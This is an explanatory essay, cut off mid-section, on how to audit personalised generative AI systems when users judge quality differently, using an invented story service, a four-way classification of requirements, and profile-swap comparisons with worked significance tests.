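# Overseeing personalised generative systems when users share no standard of quality

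## What personalised generation is and what a shared standard did for its overseers

Personalised generation means producing new text, images, audio or games whose content depends on stored or inferred facts about the user. Two people who type the same request get different results because the system also draws on a user profile, which is all the information it holds about each person, from stated tastes and past ratings to a string of numbers computed from their behaviour. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual inputs: personal details such as age and occupation, the user's own writing, clicks and purchases, facial and bodily traits, and images of things like pets and favourite objects.

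Many people already use such systems. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep a memory of the user between sessions. The image generator Midjourney builds a taste profile from a user's choices between pairs of pictures. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* gives 40 ratings as the minimum and about 200 as the point where a profile should be fairly stable. One user can apply another's profile by adding a short code to the request, according to Midjourney's documentation page *Personalization*. Google's *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* announced a feature that turns a short description into a unique ten-page book with art and narration.

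Developers, auditors and regulators have mostly checked what these systems produce against a shared standard, meaning a scale of quality that evaluators may apply to every output, whoever receives it. Personalisation makes it doubtful that one scale can apply to every output.

### How a system tailors its output

The simplest method is to write the profile into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. A developer condenses the user's history into a short description ("likes slow stories, dislikes battle scenes") and includes it with every request, while the model stays the same for everyone. Condensing the history loses detail, and Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that prompts can guide surface behaviour but do not easily reshape the underlying reasoning.

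Retrieval keeps a user's whole history. For each request, it searches that history for relevant records, such as the five sea stories the user finished, and puts only those into the prompt. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that the records can therefore differ from one request to the next. An auditor who knows the account still does not know which part of it shaped a given output. Irrelevant records can also distract the model, a weakness that *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) attributes to prompt-based methods in general.

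Other systems represent the user as numbers. A small network can map the user's history to a vector that enters the model alongside the words of the prompt. Or the developer can train small changes to the model's weights for each user, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of those weights. Even so, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, count 4.19 million trainable numbers per user in the private set-up they tested. They propose a design in which users share a stock of adjustments and each has only eight numbers of their own. In the hypernetwork paper, a second network produces a user's full set of weight changes directly from the profile, with no training for that user. An auditor can read a written profile and see that it is wrong, but cannot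 do the same with eight fitted numbers, so Gârbacea asks developers to represent preferences in a form that people can examine.

A system can also write several drafts and show the user only one. It picks the draft using a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people would like better. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of the form "A is better than B" and mostly use them to tune a language model for all users at once. An ordinary reward model is a function r(x, y) of the request x and the response y. A per-user reward model, r(u, x, y), also takes the user u, so the same response to the same request can score high for one user and low for another.

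Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tried to measure how much the choice of draft matters. They had a model write N candidates, then had an "oracle" selector, which could see the text the user had really written, pick the draft that shared the most words with it. The match kept improving as N grew. When the best of four general-purpose reward models chose from the same pools, the gains stopped almost at once. The pools contained well-matched drafts, but selecting for general quality did not find them, because the candidates were all fluent and on topic and differed in whose voice they had. However, word overlap measures how closely a draft imitates the user's writing, not how much the user would enjoy reading it.

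### Choosing from a catalogue and making something new

A film or shopping site also shows each visitor something different, but it chooses from a catalogue. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes the usual industrial arrangement as a cascade, in which early stages narrow a very large catalogue and later stages score the remaining items using richer information about the user. Newer "generative recommendation" models skip the cascade and produce item identifiers directly, but the system still maps each identifier to an existing item. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) distinguishes this from creating entirely new content for one user, though it finds the boundary blurring. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) describes a system that does create new content, generating images from a user's past ratings.

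Systems that choose from a catalogue are easier to oversee than personalised generators. An inspector can list the catalogue, look at the same item again next week, and remove a bad one for everyone at once. Many people see each popular item, so complaints about it add up. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that auditors could probe these older systems because their outputs were repeatable and enumerable. A personalised generator has no single stable behaviour to probe, but what Cha calls "a family of behaviors" that changes as people use it. A generated item does not exist until someone requests it, and that person may be the only one who ever sees it.

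### Two readers

An invented example shows the scale of the problem. A service writes and illustrates short stories for 5 million subscribers, holds a taste profile for each, and sends each of them stories that nobody else reads. If every subscriber received one story, an editor who read one every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 285 years to read them all. The service would also have a practical reason to avoid giving each subscriber a private LoRA. At 4.19 million numbers per LoRA, it would need about 21 trillion numbers in total, compared with 40 million under the design that uses eight numbers per subscriber.

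Two of the subscribers, Ruth and Owen, want opposite things. Their tastes come from *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on merging models to suit a user. The paper defines several made-up judges of short stories by the weight each gives to a list of criteria. Ruth has the literary judge's weights, and Owen has those of the genre editor, who prefers a brisk, resolved story in plain prose to a beautiful one in which little happens.

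The service writes a story for Ruth in which a retired ferry mechanic spends an afternoon clearing out his dead brother's shed. It stops before he decides whether to sell the house. Suppose that Ruth and Owen both read it and agree on every single mark out of ten:

| Criterion | Mark | Ruth's weight | Owen's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose elegance | 9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Showing rather than telling | 8 | 0.25 | 0 |
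| Imagery | 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Avoidance of purple prose | 8 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Engagement | 3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Surprise | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dialogue quality | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Coherence | 6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted total** | | **8.55** | **3.55** |

Ruth considers the story among the best things the service has sent her, while Owen would cancel the service, so the average of their totals, 6.05, represents neither opinion. Neither has misread the story, and discussing its imagery or dialogue further would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about those.

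### What the common scale made possible

A shared standard let overseers compare versions of a system, notice when quality fell, replace one trained rater with another, and judge all of the system's output from a sample. All of this assumes that a story's score does not change with the reader.

Developers usually compare versions of a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test requests with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Suppose an update to the service's underlying model makes all its stories brisker, and Ruth gives the newly generated shed story 5.15 while Owen gives it 7.55. Their average has risen from 6.05 to 6.35, so the developer ships the update. But if 60% of subscribers share Ruth's taste and 40% share Owen's, the average falls from 6.55 to 6.11 and the update is a mistake. The benchmark result depends as much on the mix of tastes among the judges as on the two versions. Gârbacea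 makes the same complaint about training. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model tuned to the average becomes direct, and the 40% get direct answers too.

More disturbingly, monitoring can miss a fault that sends stories to the wrong readers. Suppose profiles are attached to the wrong accounts across the whole subscriber base, so that Ruth's stories go to Owen and his go to her. The service still writes the same set of stories, so any score that depends on the story alone has the same average as the day before, however good the scale and however careful the raters. Owen rates his new stories 3.55, but the dashboard shows no change.

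There is evidence that an answer can be good by general standards and still fit its user poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers written for particular users, one meeting the user's own criteria and the other deliberately ignoring them. Human raters gave the answers that ignored the criteria between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but about 1.5 for fit to the user. The best reward model picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model did not see the user's profile, so this figure measures how well an evaluator can do with only a general sense of quality, not how well it could do with the profile.

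Rater agreement is the share of cases in which people who judge independently reach the same verdict (statisticians often subtract the agreement expected by chance). When it is high, a company can replace a rater with whoever is available. The usual remedies for low agreement are more training, clearer instructions and dropping raters who disagree with the rest. These remedies would get Ruth and Owen to give the same marks, but the service would lose the one fact it needed about them, which is that they judge quality differently.

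Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that research on machine-written fiction has been making this error by treating differences between readers as noise around a true value. They took five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, modelled each reader's preferences separately, and grouped the readers by the features that counted most in their models, which produced two groups. One group, mainly lay readers, cared most about readability and rich language. The other, mainly critics and writers, gave more weight to thematic development and shifts of feeling. In one dataset, lay readers preferred the machine's text in 57.59% of cases; in another, experts did so in 2.16%. Taste cannot explain all of that gap, because the texts differed too. The lay readers compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared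 machine text with stories from *The New Yorker*. The grouping is better evidence that tastes differ than the two percentages are, because it was derived from readers' judgements without any information about who was an expert.

Raters can still agree closely when they judge on somebody else's behalf. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites novels to suit a reader's profile. Ten annotators checked rankings of the rewrites against a stated profile, and the paper reports 81% agreement. This suggests that the profiles were clear, but it doesn't show whether the reader behind a profile would have ranked the rewrites in the same order, which only that reader can say.

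Sampling stops working for a related reason. If 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn stories pass a shared standard, an auditor can say that about 90% of all the stories would pass, give or take two points. But if a panel with Owen's taste judges the same 1,000, the shed story fails even though its only intended reader loved it, so the pass rate depends on the panel's taste. Asking each recipient to judge their own story removes that error, but then the auditor can learn nothing about Owen's story from Ruth's approval of hers, and a sample can easily miss small groups. If 1,000 of the 5 million subscribers share some unusual taste, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has about an 80% chance of including none of them.

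### Where a common standard may survive

Ruth and Owen could also disagree about matters other than taste. If a story presents a lethal dose of a common painkiller as a sound remedy for fever, they can check the dose in the same source, and it is equally dangerous to both. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes pairs of answers where most people would prefer the same one, such as a harmless answer over a harmful one, from open-ended requests with many good answers, on which people's preferences differ.

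Publishers Weekly's *Google Launches Personalized Gemini Storybook App to Industry Concern* (2025) quotes a consultant, Sarah Dooley, who was delighted with a Gemini story about squirrel sisters starting school because it got her daughters talking about their nerves. It also reports that Laura Holmes, the founder of another storytelling app, got several images containing nudity from her prompts. Another parent might find the squirrel story cloying, but Dooley would have no reason to care. Anyone could recognise the nudity as a fault without knowing Holmes's tastes.

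Gârbacea, who argues for personalisation, considers the objection that it removes shared standards: if every user gets a differently behaving model, nobody can audit the system or hold its maker to account. She replies that personalisation and accountability are compatible. Style, tone, length and format may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties from harm must stay the same for everyone. This seems right for facts and safety, where an overseer can still compare versions and swap raters as before. But Ruth pays for a good story, and Gârbacea's answer doesn't help an overseer judge whether she gets one.

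The boundary is also harder to maintain in fiction than a list of categories suggests. In a pilot study by Cui and colleagues with only ten participants, adapting a passage's style barely raised readers' satisfaction (from 3.43 to 3.51), while rewrites that also enriched scenes, emotions and relationships raised it to 4.27. If that result holds up, a service will have to tailor substance as well as tone to satisfy readers. Even coherence may not work as a universal rule. The literary judge whose weights Ruth borrowed gives it no weight, and Marco and colleagues found that the human-written stories experts favoured scored lower on one measure of local coherence.

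Cha says people broadly agree that slurs, explicit stereotypes and overtly abusive content are harmful. She places the difficulty in a middle ground, where people with different experiences read the same words differently. Frightening scenes belong in this middle ground. The children's librarian in *The Missing Coefficients*, who picks stories to read aloud to six- to nine-year-olds, counts them strongly against a story but accepts a brief moment of danger if the story is reassuring overall. A rule against terrifying small children can apply to every story the service writes, but the person applying it would still need to know the subscriber's age.

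## Setting requirements when tastes differ

An overseer can't check a rule such as "do not terrify small children" without first settling what to compare a story with and whose reaction counts. An output's reference is what the overseer compares it with, which may be a written rule, another output or a person's verdict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that serve people who disagree, recommends that developers state how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success. It lists whole populations, countries and subgroups as possible judges. A story for Ruth needs a narrower judge, since only Ruth can say whether it pleased her. But she is a poor judge of whether its medical advice is right, and she can't know whether Owen gets worse service than she does. "Behaves well" therefore has to become several requirements with different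 references, and these fall into four kinds.

### Four kinds of requirement

A universal requirement is a rule that every output must meet, whatever the user's taste. Outputs must be lawful, safe for the user's age, and accurate in any factual claims. Any trained reviewer can judge them against a written rule or an outside source.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "correct" answers from "reasonable" ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree. The same test helps decide which rules to make requirements. Many people would support "Stories should end hopefully", but it is at most a reasonable rule, and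 enforcing it would rule out Ruth's undecided ferry mechanic.

Another reason to keep the universal list short is that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic makes this point in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, though it also writes that clear rules make violations easier to identify. It thinks rules make most sense where errors are severe. In fiction, for example, a ban on wrong medical facts would catch a story in which a quack prescribes a lethal dose and the patient dies of it. The reviewer has to read the whole story to judge whether it presents the dose as sound.

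A different kind of requirement is that outputs fit the user's own standard. Checking this requires per-user evaluation, which judges an output by the standard of its intended reader. Sorensen and colleagues define a formal version of this requirement, which they call "steerable pluralism". A model M is steerable with respect to a set of attributes A if, for any request x and any attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, with one user's values as the attribute a. To measure faithfulness, Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking human annotators or using a reward model tuned to the attribute.

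The weakness of this test is that its reference is the profile. If the service has wrongly recorded that Ruth loves sea battles, a good sea-battle story passes and Ruth is annoyed. A developer needs her verdict as well, and can learn something from comparing the two. A story that matches the profile and displeases the reader suggests a bad profile, while a story that doesn't match the profile suggests a fault in the generator. (Some evaluation methods, PREF among them, check general quality before personal fit.)

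Assessing fairness between users means comparing what each user receives with what other people receive, or with generic output, which the same system produces for the same request without a user profile. Averages can hide unfairness. Suppose that, with personalisation, 90% of the invented story service's subscribers give marks one point higher and the other 10% give marks two points lower. The average rises by 0.7 points, yet half a million people would be better off with their profiles switched off. The benefit of personalisation, defined as the gain over the generic system for the group that gains least, is minus two points.

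Comparisons can cover more than marks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, describe users' feedback as a form of volunteer labour, and worry that minority communities will do more of it because the system suits them less well to begin with. They also warn that a system with little information about a user may profile them, making assumptions based on age, sex or place without their consent.

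The remaining kind of failure cannot be seen in any single output. Suppose one in twenty of the service's stories features a lighthouse keeper called Elias. If each subscriber receives one story, 250,000 meet Elias, and each may find him charming. Kirk and colleagues distinguish several ways in which personalisation can make things more alike. Users may come to behave more like their own past selves, more like other users the system classes as similar, or more like the technology's defaults. An analyst would need a separate comparison for each: Ruth's stories this month against hers from last year, Ruth's stories against those of subscribers with similar profiles, and the service's whole output against its generic output.

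Sorensen and colleagues' "distributional pluralism" suggests another reference point for effects of this kind. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population would, and an analyst can measure how far it departs from this. Sorensen and colleagues concede that someone has to choose the population, and that for many open-ended requests nobody has data on how often people would give each answer. Matching a population also means repeating its common opinions more often, including harmful ones. A story service, for example, has no survey data on how often villains should be foreign, so it would probably have to set its own target or compare this year's stories with last year's.

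### Ten requirements for the story service

The table applies the four kinds to the invented service. The failures are invented too.

| Requirement | Kind | Reference | Who judges | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nothing unlawful | Universal | The law where the subscriber lives | Trained reviewer, with a lawyer for hard cases | A story threatens a real, named neighbour |
| Is safe for the reader's age | Universal | A written rule for each age band | Children's editor who knows the reader's age | A seven-year-old's bedtime story ends with the child still lost in the woods |
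| Is true where it claims facts | Universal | A reliable outside source | Fact-checker | A trustworthy doctor in the story recommends a lethal dose |
| Pleases the subscriber | Fit | The subscriber's verdict | The subscriber | Owen gets the shed story |
| Keeps to limits the subscriber has stated | Fit | The subscriber's written list | Any reviewer who has the list | Ruth asked for no hospital scenes and gets one |
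| Does not change its subject because of a name | Fairness | The story for the same request and tastes under another name | Reviewer comparing many pairs | Women's names bring more weddings |
| Gives every group some gain from personalisation | Fairness | Generic output | Subscribers in each group | Readers over 70 prefer the generic stories |
| Asks no group to work much harder for a good story | Fairness | The number of corrections other groups make | Analyst with the logs | Readers of Caribbean English correct ten stories before one fits, and others correct two |
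| Stays varied across subscribers | Population | Last year's stories | Analyst, then an editor | Elias appears in one story in twenty |
| Takes its villains from no single country | Population | A limit the service set in advance | Analyst | Each villain suits the story, but six in ten share a nationality |

The row on stated limits is useful because it turns a personal standard into something a stranger can check. A reviewer can find hospital scenes without sharing Ruth's dislike of them. The service could ask subscribers to write down more of their tastes in this form, but that takes effort, and Ruth probably could not write down what makes an ending good.

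The requirements can also conflict. If most readers who meet Elias love him, removing him makes the stories more varied but those readers less happy. Sorensen and colleagues recommend scoring each objective separately. One version of a system is a "Pareto improvement" on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If Ruth's and Owen's verdicts count as separate objectives, the update that made all the stories brisker was not a Pareto improvement, because it pleased Owen and disappointed Ruth. Going back to the old version would not be one either. With ten requirements and millions of readers, Pareto improvements will be rare.

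To choose between such versions, a developer needs what Sorensen and colleagues call a commensurating function, which combines the separate scores into one number. Its weights express a decision about whose interests count for how much, so they can't be found by reading the stories. An auditor can still ask the developer to write the weights down before seeing the results. Universal requirements are better left out of the combined score, since otherwise high scores for charming stories could offset a lethal dose.

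### How far a user may customise

Someone has to decide which rules a user's taste can't change. Kirk and colleagues split this into two decisions: which aspects of behaviour may vary, and how far each may vary. They would let a model be rude or sarcastic if its user likes that, but think a racist one risks serious harm to other people. Political views might vary within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism. They also separate restrictions, which are things a system should not do, such as write hate speech, from requirements, which are things it should do, such as present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal.

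Their proposal, "personalisation within bounds", assigns these decisions to three tiers:

- **Tier One** covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block it.
- **Tier Two** covers restrictions and requirements that a company adopts because of its own values. Either the model's provider or the company that builds an application on the model can impose them.
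- **Tier Three** covers what the user wants, within the space that the other tiers leave.

A lower tier of requirements can't override a higher one. Suppose a story service licenses its language model from another firm. That firm blocks threats against real people, the service adds age rules, and a user named Ruth chooses unresolved endings. If Ruth later sets up an account for her grandson, the age rules still prevent his stories from ending with a child lost in the woods, whatever she prefers.

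Under this arrangement, an overseer can identify who was responsible for preventing each failure. It is much less useful for deciding where to set the limits, since Tier Two depends on whatever the companies value. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a limit set by the maker of a widely used model affects every application built on it, and call this both an opportunity and a threat.

"Personalisation within Bounds" uses the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for the risk that a few people decide for everyone. It reports that five contractors supplied half the data for one OpenAI project that trained a model on human feedback, and that about 20 workers supplied 80% for an Anthropic project. These figures weaken the case for going back to a single standard, because the standard that personalisation replaces was partly the taste of a couple of dozen people.

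Sorensen and colleagues also favour customisation within guardrails, and admit that any choice of which attributes users may steer by can be subjective or arbitrary. Their paper includes an alternative that avoids this choice, an "Overton pluralistic" model, which presents all the reasonable answers to a question to everyone instead of selecting one to suit the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this. This approach suits the cannabis question well, and a service could adopt it as a Tier Two requirement for factual answers. It is little help with fiction, because the ferry mechanic's story can have only one ending.

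OpenAI's published rules limit what a user's preference can change, partly according to how the user expressed it. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. In the December 2025 edition, the levels from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules, which mostly prohibit things like helping with catastrophic or direct physical harm. Only OpenAI can set or change system rules, which may vary with a user's age. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level".

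The two lowest levels matter most for a user profile. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that tone and style are guidelines, so a model may adjust them from hints such as the user's history. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which a user can change only by an explicit instruction, so the change stays visible. OpenAI requires this because these defaults should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

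If a model tells two users different things about a vaccine, an auditor should be able to find an explicit instruction behind the difference. A pattern in a user's past clicks does not justify it. The distinction between explicit instructions and inferred preferences is harder to apply to stored memories. A user may have typed "assume herbal remedies work" while planning a fantasy novel two years ago and since forgotten it. That was an explicit instruction, but it would be odd to treat it as consent to bad medical advice today.

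A user's age, unlike taste, can tighten the rules. The *Model Spec* adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say the assistant should refuse them sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, among other things. The notes record a further update on 18 August 2026, which covered relationships with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, but they mention no change to the rule on personalisation.

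The rules have gaps that matter for the story service. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the limit on personalisation but doesn't require them to, so a service built on its models could let profiles change more than ChatGPT does, subject to the root and system rules and OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI also says that the *Model Spec* describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory, and that its models do not yet fully follow the document. With the March explanation, it released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's claims as possible. An auditor can use the document as a reference but must still check whether a personalised product meets it.

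Anthropic relies less on rules of this sort. It generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in its models, alongside a short list of hard constraints, and accepts that this makes their behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. A model with good judgement might handle the two-year-old fantasy note better than any rule would, but an auditor who disagreed with the result would find it harder to show that anyone had broken a commitment.

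### Cha's objection to fixed definitions of harm

The table is based on the assumption that an overseer can describe a failure before it happens. Cha disputes this for what she calls experiential harms, those that users can recognise for themselves and report feeling bad about. She argues that auditors of generative systems commonly make three mistaken assumptions about these harms.

One assumption behind auditing is that auditors can specify harm outside real interaction. Many audits test a model offline, with isolated requests and no user profile or memory. The results may not hold for a system that changes with use, and some harm emerges only over a long exchange. Cha cites cases involving suicide and the generation of child sexual abuse material as severe failures that such audits may miss.

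Another assumption is that harm is the same for everyone in a group. Auditors often compare broad categories such as race or gender, but two people in the same category can read the same reply in opposite ways. Cha cites psychological research that found such disagreement about cultural appropriation. Inviting a few representatives to speak for a community doesn't remove the problem, because they may hide disagreement within it or impose the views of its more powerful members. Dividing people into finer groups also soon stops working, because the groups become too small. If the story service described its subscribers by ten traits with four possible values each, there would be more than a million combinations and, on average, fewer than five subscribers in each.

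The last assumption is that harm is static. Cha imagines a user who at first enjoys recommendations for food from her own culture, but finds the same recommendations reductive after learning to recognise stereotyping. Cha cites research in which people's knowledge of history affected whether they perceived racism, and in which circumstances could prime people to see harm in remarks that had seemed ambiguous. A user's verdict may therefore be wrong a few months later.

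A personalised system could learn each user's idea of harm, as it learns their taste in stories, but Cha argues that this would put a greater burden on minorities than on other users. Language models tend to default to the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People whose outlook is very different will see more bad outputs and have to correct them more often, usually without knowing whether their corrections work.

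They would also give up more privacy. Users who are already well served by the defaults can say little about themselves, but others may have to explain their background, and the system may guess it from their objections even if they don't. Cha borrows the phrase "personalization double bind" for this situation, in which users who refuse personalisation get defaults designed around the majority and those who accept it risk being stereotyped. As an example, she cites a finding that GPT recommended *Black Panther* more often to names associated with Black people and *Little Women* more often to names associated with women.

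Cha would let users mark a harmful moment as it happens and, if they wish, say why. The system would treat the mark as that person's interpretation and adjust what it does next. To spread the work, users could also adopt, change or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences. She admits that users may not trust a large company with these reports, that the company may ignore them, that people may misuse them, and that a changing standard makes accountability harder. The shared descriptions may not solve the privacy problem either, since users who adopt one written by a particular community reveal something about themselves to the company.

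Cha's argument doesn't affect the definitions in four rows of the table. She exempts harms that nearly everyone recognises, which surely include a threat against a named neighbour. The row on lethal doses stands because a lethal dose is just as dangerous to a reader who doesn't notice it. The rows on variety and villains stand because her argument concerns experiential harms, which users can identify themselves, and no single reader can see what the other 4,999,999 received.

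It weakens five others to different degrees. It applies fully to whether a story pleases its subscriber, if we extend it from harm to disappointment, and to whether every group gains, since a group's average can hide members who lose. An age band can't capture what frightens a particular child, and a list of limits goes out of date. The test with changed names can show that women get more weddings in their stories, but not which women mind. Such comparisons are still worth making, since Cha's own evidence about film recommendations comes from comparing names associated with different groups.

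The row on how hard each group has to work covers her concern about labour. She plausibly infers the extra work from the models' defaults, but her position paper does not measure it, so the size of the burden is unknown. A service could measure this by counting corrections if it could group subscribers without requiring them to disclose more about themselves.

Her point about interaction also applies to the four remaining rows, though her exemption obscures this. A reviewer can define an unlawful threat in advance and still never see one if the system writes it only for an account with a two-year history of violent revenge stories. An audit without profiles could pass the service on every universal requirement and miss that story. The overseer therefore has to test with profiles switched on, even for rules that nearly everyone accepts.

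## Comparing what different profiles receive for the same request

One way to test a service with profiles switched on is to send it the same request several times, changing only the profile, and use each output as a reference for the others. Reviewers only have to describe each story, for example by noting whether it has a frightening ending, without deciding which is better. People with opposite tastes can usually agree on a description, as Ruth and Owen did with the shed story.

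### Three comparisons

An auditor compares personalised output with generic output to find out whether a profile has any effect. In the invented story service, the auditor might request a story about a night ferry crossing 20 times with Ruth's profile and 20 times with no profile. A reviewer who doesn't know which stories used the profile then marks those with unresolved endings. If the reviewer marks 15 of the stories with Ruth's profile and 4 of those without, the profile is changing the endings.

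That result doesn't show that the service is responding to Ruth in particular, since any profile might make the prompt longer and the endings vaguer. The auditor can check this with a profile swap, sending the same request with Owen's profile in place of Ruth's and changing nothing else. The table gives invented counts for two services that would look identical without the swap.

| Profile in use | Unresolved endings out of 20, service 1 | Unresolved endings out of 20, service 2 |
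|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth's | 15 | 15 |
| Owen's | 3 | 14 |

Service 1 writes unresolved endings for Ruth. Service 2 writes them for anyone who has a profile.

To check for unequal treatment, an auditor needs two profiles that differ only in one attribute that should not matter, such as the user's name. The auditor can make them by copying one profile and changing the name in the copy. Ruth's and Owen's profiles would not work, because they differ in almost everything and should produce different stories. Changing the name may not be enough, because a history that mentions "my husband" still hints at the user's sex. If the service stores each subscriber's tastes as eight fitted numbers, there is no name to change, so the auditor would have to edit the history and have the service refit the numbers.

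None of these comparisons shows whether a story is good. If Ruth's and Owen's profiles were swapped, the gap between their accounts would be just as large, with 3 unresolved endings on hers and 15 on his. An auditor would have to read the profiles or ask the readers to learn that each was getting stories suited to the other. Equal treatment doesn't prove quality either, since two users with different names may get equally dull stories.

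### Why each request has to be repeated

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request with the same profile can produce a different story each time. Suppose profiles A and B are identical except that A has a man's name and B a woman's, and that over many requests 60% of A's stories and 25% of B's end frighteningly. An auditor who requests one story for each profile has a 45% chance of getting a frightening ending only for A, a 10% chance of getting one only for B, and a 45% chance of getting the same kind of ending for both.

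With 20 stories for each profile, suppose the auditor counts 12 frightening endings for A and 5 for B, a gap of 35 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain it, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. If the name made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, and the standard error would be:

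√(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.156

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. A gap that large would arise by chance in roughly one test in 40, so it is significant at the usual 5% level.

However, an auditor will probably also test for differences in weddings, villains, dialogue, length and many other features besides frightening endings. If the auditor runs 50 such tests at the 5% level on a service that treats both names identically, an average of 2.5 will raise a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

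The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests must then meet a 0.1% level, which requires a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. Under this standard, 12 against 5 no longer counts as evidence, and the auditor would need about 44 stories per profile to meet it at the same rates. A less demanding option is to use the 50 tests only to pick the most worrying feature, then test that feature alone on new stories.

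The profile must also stay the same throughout the test. If the service saves each story to the account and avoids repeating itself, earlier requests will affect later results, so the auditor has to restore the profile before each request.

### Answers in real accounts and answers offline

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared personalised with unpersonalised answers on a larger scale. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for a field evaluation, in which participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts, with their profiles active, and copied back the answers. For the offline evaluation, they sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without profiles.

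Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or haircuts, and field answers were more varied than offline ones for all nine. When the prompt asked for five companies the user might like, 93% of offline answers included Tesla and 91% included Patagonia, compared with 35% and 37% of field answers.

The other four prompts came from standard benchmarks, two on science and two on everyday ethics. For one of the science questions, the field answers included all four options, although only one is correct. Wang and colleagues had chosen questions on which the offline answers already varied, so answers to most factual questions probably vary less. Still, the result matters for universal requirements, because the correct answer should not depend on the user's profile.

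They also tried to reproduce the effect without real users, by giving the models three kinds of scripted profile:

- **History** put a randomly chosen conversation from a public collection of chats before the question.
- **Retrieval** searched that collection for the conversations most relevant to the question.
- **Description** told the model about an imaginary person, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village.

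Descriptions generally produced more varied recommendations than real accounts did, while the other two kinds produced less varied ones. An auditor who used only one kind could therefore overstate or understate the effect of real profiles (whether simulated users are valid stand-ins is a larger question).

Wang and colleagues used scripted profiles for a larger test of accuracy, putting 514 benchmark questions to each model with 10 different scripted users. A single model's scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, every run with a history or a description scored below every offline run. Developers who measure accuracy only offline may therefore publish figures that differ from the accuracy users get with personalisation.

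The fall from 93% to 35% may not be the effect of personalisation alone, because the profile was not the only thing that changed. The offline requests went through the API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model from their own programs, while the users typed into a chat product, which can add its own instructions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, describes a message that ChatGPT gives the model before adding the user's profile.

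Separating the two effects would require a third group of answers, from chat accounts with empty profiles, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Their survey did record how many memories each ChatGPT user had stored, including none, so their data might allow a rough comparison.

Each participant also asked each question only once, so the variety in answers could come from stable differences between users or from a chat product that gives everyone more random answers. Only repeated requests from the same accounts could show which. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account, so those who finished may not be typical. The study is good evidence that offline tests miss behaviour that users see, but weaker evidence of how much of it their profiles cause.

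### How much of the effect is specific to the user

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, used profile swaps to measure specificity. Their system retrieves records of a user's past actions, such as the headline a journalist gave an article, and decides which to add to the prompt and when to stop. They tested it on six tasks, including predicting a user's star ratings and writing headlines in a user's style. For each task, they knew what the user had actually written or chosen.

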